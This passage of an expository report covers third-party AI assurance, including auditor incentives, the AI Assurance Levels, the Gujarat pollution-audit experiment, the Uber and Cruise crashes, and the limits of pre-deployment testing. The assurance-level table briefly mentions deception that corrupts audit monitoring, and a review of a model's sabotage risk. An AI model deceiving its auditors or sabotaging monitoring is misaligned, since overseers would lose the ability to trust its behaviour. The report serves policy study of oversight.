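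The profession that would sell such services is still unsettled. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, is based on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees agreed that assurance is meant to check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that a team needs technical, legal and risk-management skills, but they disagreed about what the work consists of. Those from finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined procedure, while others used it as shorthand with clients.

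Most of them favoured certifying assurance professionals, but they disagreed about who should do it, and some doubted that it would raise the quality of the work. They were also divided on technical standards, which make the work more consistent but can narrow what an assessor looks at. They expected regulation and commercial pressure to shape the profession most. With governments cutting back on regulation, Groves and colleagues think companies may increasingly buy assurance to protect their reputations and reassure customers and investors. They also cite an estimate that only about 80 of the more than 500 British firms selling AI assurance specialise in it.

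This lack of agreement is a serious weakness for the triage market. Certificates worked in the example because a poor supplier could not get one. If nobody has settled what an assessor must check, a poor supplier can look for an assessor who checks very little.

Researchers disagree about what makes an assessor "independent". Kim and colleagues count any assessor outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. Groves and colleagues require that the assessor have no contract with the company, and call a hired outsider a "second party". Under this stricter definition, most of the "third-party" audits that a company could buy would not qualify.

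### The four AI Assurance Levels

Buyers also need to know how much they can learn from an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. After a very thorough audit, an auditor may conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are bad, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
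|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, with some internal documents and interviews | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
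| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, record or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the first level, an auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Suppose a company's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, but its engineers use a stronger internal model without those safeguards. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot could be accurate and still give a badly misleading picture of the company. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and compare written policy with what staff do. These checks can catch carelessness but not determined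 fraud. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and say the most advanced developers should reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on its models' sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began quickly.

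A company may pay its own auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2, but at AAL-3 the money must come from another source, and at AAL-4 Brundage and colleagues expect that governments will probably have to take part. So an ordinary market, in which the company hires its auditor, covers only the levels at which the auditor cannot rule out deception. Price is not the main obstacle, since a few million dollars a year is little to a company with billions in revenue.

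Even at the lower levels, independence is hard to achieve in such a small industry. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would examine. An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on developers for access to the next model, which may make it reluctant to publish bad news about the current one.

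### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees confirm on its behalf that a new airliner's design meets FAA rules. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to do all the checking itself.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in all (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

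After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had an inherent conflict of interest. The report documented several cases in which these employees failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and the design did not change enough. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, although federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing did not report the test result, and the law did not require it to.

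Public employment protects safety assessors only if the body they work for will act on what they find. The committee blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (Axios, 2020) reports that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those experts were public employees and had reached their own conclusions, but this made no difference because their superiors sided with the manufacturer.

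The FAA responded that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Flying on large airliners was indeed very safe under much the same system of delegation. The 737 MAX shows how a conflict of interest can lead to disaster, but measuring how often such conflicts distort an assessor's findings requires comparing assessors who have the conflict with assessors who do not.

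### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Economists made that comparison in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

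Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although the scheme had safeguards that AI companies' critics would recognise. Auditors needed set qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly. An auditor who took every sample would have lost money, so many evidently did not take them all. The factories wanted a report saying they complied, and competition had driven down the price of that report.

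The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

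Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory met the pollution limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, says in its summary *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that the gap between reported and actual pollution was especially wide for airborne particulates. Auditors under the old system reported 7% of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59%. These auditors placed nearly three-quarters of factories just under the limit, where only 19% belonged.

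Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when the factory was not their customer, so the new system did not work simply by bringing in more honest people.

Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders.

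Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the results, because they estimate that honest work added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs while the fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about money could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. They argue that the changes support one another. Repeat visits do little if a factory can still dismiss a strict auditor, and assigning auditors at random does not help much unless the fee covers the work.

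Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice. Factories still pay, but the cost is fixed. This suggests that Gujarat's regulator thought the main danger was factories' power to choose an auditor and bargain over the fee. Nobody has tested the permanent version as carefully as the original.

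India's national rules of 2025 are less clear. According to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, they provide for auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to have financial ties to the industries they audit. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

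The Gujarat results apply to AI with two reservations. First, some judgements about AI safety cannot be checked by measurement. A second engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, and evaluators can repeat a test of an AI model in much the same way, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Second, random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Frontier AI has a handful of specialist organisations, and randomly assigning experts on deception to judge a biological risk would make little sense.

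The warning about incentives applies more directly to AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to accept disclosure rules, limits on consulting for clients, and waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat also had professional safeguards on paper, and auditors still invented results for the customers who chose them. Brundage and colleagues accept that such rules are not enough, and want research on other ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy.

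### What to fund and what to sell

The hospital in the triage example and the regulator in Gujarat both relied on certificates that somebody else had paid for, but the hospital was also the supplier's customer. If certified tools kept failing, hospitals would stop paying extra for certification, and suppliers would stop buying it. People living downstream of a dye works are not its customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. A market in assurance therefore works best when the people who rely on a certificate can see how the product performs and can refuse to buy it, and it works worst for bystanders.

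Private firms can sell expert time, and for many products they can sell it directly to the developer. A company that wants to know whether its document-tagging tool works has good reason to hire a good assessor and listen to the findings. Firms can also sell developers advice during development, as long as the adviser does not later certify the result.

Test methods need public money, particularly those that do not also improve the product, because every developer would rather use another's methods than pay for its own. Governments could pay for the methods and publish them, while keeping the live test questions secret. Standards should likewise be free to read once a law depends on them, because a fee shuts out some of the people they are meant to protect and saves the public very little.

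A disclosure rule would do more than funding to make incident data available. Companies already hold the records, and each would gain from seeing the others', but none wants to publish first. A rule that applies to all of them at the same time removes most of the disadvantage of publishing.

Private firms can still certify systems that can hurt bystanders if the developer cannot choose its assessor or negotiate the fee. A levy on developers' revenue could pay for the assessments. At 0.01%, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would contribute $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. Someone also has to check the assessors, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body could withdraw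 an assessor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

The engineers would still sell their measurements, as the sceptic wanted, but under conditions that a market would not produce by itself. For robotaxis, a city could choose the assessor, charge the company a fixed fee, send a second team to repeat some of the tests, and publish the results. The company would pay because its cars create the risk, and pedestrians would have the same right as its investors to read the findings, at no charge.

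## Who bears the harm when deployed systems fail

The argument that developers owe assurance to society assumes that when AI-enabled systems fail, much of the harm falls on people who neither built the system nor chose to use it. Pedestrians, for example, have a strong claim to see a robotaxi company's safety findings only if its cars put them at risk. If the harm fell mostly on customers, they could demand better products or go elsewhere, and assurance could be left largely to buyers and sellers.

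Failed systems can harm third parties in four ways. A system may physically injure a bystander. An organisation may use it to make decisions about people who had no say in its use, such as job applicants. A user may deliberately harm someone with it. And a failure may spread through shared infrastructure.

### Two pedestrians

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, she was roughly 370 feet away. The software tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, as Fortune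 (2018) reported from the preliminary findings.

When the software determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken more braking than Uber's system allowed. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such emergencies and relied on the safety driver to step in. It had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking Volvo had built into the car. The driver was looking down towards a mobile phone and looked up about a second before impact. Herzberg died and the driver was unhurt.

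The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. The crash is still a fair example of third-party harm, because Uber decided how far to rely on one person's attention and the person harmed was outside the car. People cross outside crosswalks every day, and a company that tests cars on public streets has to expect it.

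Uber's automated vehicle killed a bystander during a test, so even the small trials that precede deployment at scale can be deadly. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB asked federal regulators to require companies to go through a review process before testing on public roads.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and drove off. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Its sensors had not detected that she was underneath, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Cruise said the car had mistaken the collision for a side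 impact. Pulling over after a minor bump sensibly clears the road, but it is dangerous when the car hasn't located the person. The next month, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023).

Cruise (2024) later published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. At 3:45 the morning after the crash, a Cruise director messaged colleagues about the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials that day. In the briefings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but in most of them they did not mention the dragging, assuming officials would ask. In three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw only a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

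Cruise did send the full video that day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. But Cruise's written reports one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging, which it first included in an update the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and Cruise amended four of its crash reports. California's Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024, Cruise resolved a criminal charge by admitting that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000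 and comply with conditions for three years, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke them.

That admission fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. It had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers and none of the regulators.

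An accident in the middle of San Francisco, with police and firefighters at the scene, is about as visible as an AI failure can be, but officials still depended on the company for the most important recording of it. Victims of the other kinds of harm often have much less evidence.

### Decisions, misuse and shared failures

Emergency patients do not choose the triage tool, and job applicants do not choose the software that ranks applications. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity, cites a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that found several sources of bias in machine learning at financial firms. These led to unfair results for people in protected or vulnerable groups.

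They also cite Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It often calculated debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but an AI system could cause the same kind of harm. The agency saved staff time, while recipients had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing.

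An AI system may be working as its developer intended when someone uses it to harm others. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, more than any other cause. For example, fraudsters impersonated company executives to steal money, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind such images, it was built on an open-source model, which its developer could not withdraw.

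Li and colleagues infer that testing what a model can do mainly protects its users, whose most common problem was false output. To protect the targets of misuse, a developer also has to study what people do with the model. That is a good reason to broaden testing before release, though no developer can foresee every fraud.

Shared infrastructure can spread harm furthest. If an attacker takes over an AI agent that has access to many of a company's systems, the damage may reach its customers and partners. Coldicutt and colleagues report that the Bank of England has warned about financial firms' dependence on a small number of AI providers. A July 2024 accident that did not involve AI suggests the possible scale. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled flights and hospitals cancelled appointments.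 Most of the affected passengers and patients had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. Concern about this kind of harm rests more on such analogies than on a record of AI failures.

### Evidence from incident databases

Public databases, which researchers and volunteers compile mainly from news reports, provide the closest thing to a count of AI's victims. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) labelled the groups harmed in all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They separate users from members of the public, whom they define as people harmed during ordinary activities that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. Job applicants and employees have their own categories, and one incident can fall into several, so the victims are not simply either users or bystanders.

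Victims seldom get a public answer. In 2023, the database's editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers, and only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have one. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that harmed organisations get a fuller response than harmed individual users.

Li and colleagues found that most of their 499 incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the AI system. But they also discuss a study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which the vast majority of the harm fell on the person directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI accounts for the difference, since a deepfake usually targets someone other than the person who makes it.

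That is plausible, but the methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the reports, while Li and colleagues read them and assumed the worst case when a report left the outcome unclear. Researchers may also disagree about whether a job applicant "interacts" with the software that scores the application. We can fairly conclude that most reported incidents with generative AI harm third parties, but not that the same is true of AI as a whole.

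The news also gives a distorted sample. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to be over-represented because they make good stories, and problems in training data or safeguards to be under-represented because companies have little reason to publicise them. Harm that builds up over years rarely appears because the databases Li and colleagues used record single events. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that many databases contain too little information about who was affected.

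*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that underreporting is so widespread that even a database which overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That helps in estimating total harm, but not in estimating how it is divided between users and non-users, because the two groups' incidents may go unreported at different rates. A rejected loan applicant, unlike a driver whose car's software fails, may not know that a system has failed. Counting incidents also gives one lawyer's embarrassment the same weight as a fraud with thousands of victims.

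*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes an incident report form with separate boxes for the numbers of users and non-users affected. If companies had to fill it in, researchers would no longer have to guess these figures from newspaper stories.

### What a company counts

Companies' filings to investors suggest which of these harms they treat as risks to themselves. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents and the filings of 328 companies involved in them. They could compare 1,901 of the incidents with filings from both before and after. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

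Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Alphabet's filings, for instance, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

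The results depend partly on how closely a disclosure has to match an incident. But even if any mention of harm from AI counted, 26% of the incidents would still have no match. The filings show that harm to outsiders can stay off a company's list of risks when it is unlikely to cost the company anything. They do not prove that companies were unaware of the harms they left out, since the purpose of the filings is to inform investors.

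Economists would expect a company to take too much risk when outsiders bear part of the loss. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend protecting it from attack. An attack succeeds with probability *p* and, if it does, costs the company *L* and outsiders *eL*. The company's expected loss is therefore *pL*, while the expected loss to society, including the company, is *(1 + e)pL*.

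Suppose *p* is 0.01, *L* is $10 million and *e* is 4. The company counts an expected loss of $100,000, but society bears $500,000. If the release is worth $300,000 before losses, the company expects to come out $200,000 ahead and goes through with it. Society ends up $200,000 worse off. (A company that could not pay even for the harm courts held it responsible for would count less still.)

Society would break even on this release if *e* were 2. Choi's illustrative values, which are not estimated from data, range from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, and the release would still be worthwhile at any of them. An externality therefore shows that the company's profit is a poor guide to whether a release is harmful, but not that the release is harmful.

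A company that ignores losses to outsiders will also spend too little on security. In Choi's illustration for financial services, where outsiders lose as much as the company does, the company would deploy AI at a level of 1.84 on an index with arbitrary units. A planner who controlled both deployment and security and counted everyone's losses would choose about 0.53 and spend roughly twice as much on security per unit of deployment. A regulator who could limit deployment but not improve security would allow only 0.26. On these figures, society can safely accept about twice as much deployment if someone can make the company protect it properly. Good assurance could therefore benefit companies that want to expand, as well as the people it protects.

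### Costs along the supply chain

Coldicutt and colleagues look beyond failures to how AI is made and run. They reviewed 333 sources on infrastructure, workers and the environment, and concluded that the people with the least power to shape AI bear a disproportionate share of its harms. These include workers in poorer countries, communities near mines and data centres, and people subject to biased automated decisions.

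Robots do spare factory workers injuries and heavy repetitive work, and AI does help banks detect fraud, but the benefits and costs often go to different people. A camera system may make a dangerous workplace safer for its staff, while badly paid workers in another country labelled the images it was trained on. Some data labellers in Kenya earn as little as $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours. Campaigners estimate that a supercomputer powered by gas turbines in a poor, mostly Black area of Memphis has increased the city's smog by 30% to 60%.

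The review is better at identifying who might lose than at measuring how much. Its literature search lasted only 20 days, and its sources range from academic papers to news reports and social media posts. It does not add up gains and losses, and the smog figure comes from opponents of the site.

Most of these costs also arise when AI works as intended, so tests of whether a system fails will not reveal them. Coldicutt's *An End-to-End View of AI Safety* calls for assurance to cover the whole supply chain, including data on working conditions and environmental effects. Buyers should have that information, but labour and environmental inspectors are better placed to check it than the engineers who test a car's brakes. A safety case that covered both wages in Kenya and cars' stopping distances would probably assess both badly.

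### When users lose and bystanders gain

Users themselves sometimes bear the harm, contrary to the premise that it falls on third parties. The first recorded death involving a self-driving car, in 2016, was of a Tesla owner whose car, in Autopilot mode, failed to detect a truck crossing its path. A lawyer who uses a chatbot and submits cases it invented may anger the judge, though the client may suffer too. Li and colleagues also warn that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking may fall largely on users. The databases rarely capture such harms, so they may understate users' share.

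Harm to users gives a different reason for assurance than harm to bystanders does. Users can stop using a dangerous product only if they recognise the danger, and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may be the last to notice. Their problem is more like that of a hospital that cannot tell good triage tools from poor ones than that of a pedestrian harmed by a product someone else bought.

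Third parties can also benefit from AI they did not choose. The woman in San Francisco was in front of the Cruise car only because a human driver had hit her first. If driverless cars crash less than human drivers, as Waymo's record suggests its cars may, pedestrians benefit even if they never ride in one. A bank's fraud detection can likewise protect people who have never heard of it.

A company has too little reason to count the gains its release brings to outsiders, just as it has too little reason to count their losses. If the release in Choi's model also spared outsiders $250,000 of harm that they suffer under the present system, society would gain $550,000 and bear $500,000 in expected losses. A regulator who looked only at the harm the release could cause outsiders would stop it, leaving society $50,000 worse off.

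## How much can be shown before deployment

A regulator who weighs the expected harm of a release against its benefits needs to know how likely the system is to fail. Choi's model takes that probability as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it. If assurance must come before deployment, they have to do this before the system has had much use. Deployment at scale makes the estimate harder, because a system that runs a billion times a day must fail extremely rarely to keep the number of failures small, and confirming such a low rate takes an enormous number of trials.

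### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose testers try a system *n* times and it never fails. Let *p* be the chance of failure on each trial, and assume the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of a clean record is then *(1 − p)ⁿ*. A clean record is very unlikely if *p* is large, so testers who have one can rule out large values of *p*, by convention those that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

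If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the largest failure rate *p* that testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95% upper bound the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the system might still fail as often as once in 100 uses. After a million, it might still fail three times in a million. If people then use it a billion times a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. The system may be perfect, but the tests have not shown it. To lower the upper bound to three failures a day, the testers would need a billion clean trials, equal to a full day of real use. A single failure would raise the bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where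 *n* is the number of trials, so they would need nearly 60% more trials to bring it back down.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system stays the same. A million robotaxi rides in dry weather provide very little evidence about safety in snow. Strictly speaking, every software update resets *n* to zero unless engineers can argue that the change could not have made anything worse.

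The same arithmetic can help decide how fast to expand. After *n* uses without a failure, up to three failures could be expected in the next *n* uses, or up to 3,000 in the next 1,000 × *n*. A staged rollout therefore limits harm best when each stage is not much larger than all previous use combined.

### Test-driving a robotaxi

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

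That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were the same as that of human drivers, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

More frequent harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars have an injury rate at least as low. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that in about two months, though real cars will injure some people and so would need to drive more miles. A low injury rate may not mean a low death rate, because the ratio between the two may differ between software and people. A car could have fewer minor collisions than a careful driver and still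 fail to brake for someone it had been tracking for five seconds, as the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg did.

Kalra and Paddock point out that the safer cars become, the harder it is to measure exactly how safe they are. But a large improvement over human drivers takes far fewer miles to show than a small one. A car as deadly as a human driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, while a car ten times safer has a 74% chance. A car that is only 20% safer would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is safer than a human driver.

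A city may also want to know how safe the cars are for pedestrians, who have the least say in whether they are deployed. If pedestrians make up a fifth of road deaths, as in Koopman and Widen's imagined city, the company would need five times as many miles, about 1.4 billion, to show that its cars kill no more pedestrians than human drivers do.

Miles on this scale come from cars in service. Waymo's 51,000 rides a day in California, at an assumed five miles each, would add up to 275 million miles in about three years. Direct evidence about deaths is not available before cars are in service, which is a strong argument for some kind of staged rollout. Kalra and Paddock were more cautious than "release and see". They wanted regulations designed to change as evidence came in and new ways of demonstrating safety besides test-driving, and they expected some uncertainty to remain even with both.

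The targets may also be too low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote a chief executive of Volkswagen who thought that cutting Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused all 320. They report wide agreement that the cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Under the rule of three, showing that they are 100 times safer would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, which the fleet of 100 cars would need more than 1,200 years to drive.

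### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation rules require any failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the combined working lives of all planes of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another *n* without failing are about even. Confidence that it will run for a billion hours would therefore require about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

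Butler and Finelli had done similar calculations at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether testers could improve the software during the test by fixing each fault as they found it. Using data from six programs, they projected how the failure rate would fall as engineers removed more bugs. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. To reach the aviation standard, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The search slows as the software improves because each remaining bug is rarer than those already fixed.

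Systems that receive few inputs are an exception, because a computer can run the tests much faster than inputs would arrive in real use. By Butler and Finelli's formula, if a system takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could reach the aviation standard in about 16 months. This approach might suit a system like the hospital triage tool, which a computer could run on thousands of old cases in minutes. But Butler and Finelli warn that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right. For triage, that means finding out what happened to the patient afterwards, and for a chatbot's legal advice, it means paying a lawyer to read it.

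Computing has also become much cheaper since 1993. A million simulated copies of a flight-control program could now run for a combined billion hours in about six weeks. But the result would only be as good as the simulation, and its designers are most likely to have left out the kind of event that happens once in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, largely agreed with the NASA researchers. They found that requirements for the most critical software were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could do, more often because of the difficulty of demonstrating that a system met them than of building one that did. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-related software, with the caveat that ultra-high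 reliability is very difficult to show this way.

### Design arguments, backups and guards

Airliners are certified and very safe, so engineers must rely on something besides testing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as near-complete understanding of how the critical parts of a system work. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that address them, specify a design that meets the requirements, and check that the finished software follows the design. If they do this well, they have good reason to believe the software contains no dangerous faults, even before anyone tests it.

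A clean test record is more informative when engineers already have reason to believe that a program has no faults. Suppose they are 95% confident of this, and the fault they fear would cause a failure once in 10,000 hours on average. After 30,000 clean hours, the chance that the fault exists drops from 5% to about 0.3%. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 10 million hours, the same test leaves the chance at almost exactly 5%. For faults that cause failures this rarely, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the argument about the program's design.

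Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that engineers with this kind of prior confidence can take *n* failure-free hours as good evidence for another 10*n*. Only a few planes of a new type fly in the first year, so engineers can begin with confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours rather than a billion. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. Each year of service then provides evidence for the next, when more planes fly. This staged rollout starts from a strong argument that the design is sound.

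Assurance is weakest at deciding what the system should do. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that software met its safety requirements. They attribute the software failures that did occur to flawed requirements. The requirements for Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, did not deal properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, so better testing of the code against its specification would not have helped.

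When engineers cannot make one component reliable enough, they may add a backup. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in 100 million. But if 1% of the inputs that defeat the first program also defeat the second, perhaps because some inputs are hard for any program, both will fail on one in a million, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli showed that engineers cannot establish independence at these levels by experiment, because that would take as much testing as they were trying to avoid. A backup almost certainly helps, but it is hard to say by how much. It is even harder with learned components, because two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs.

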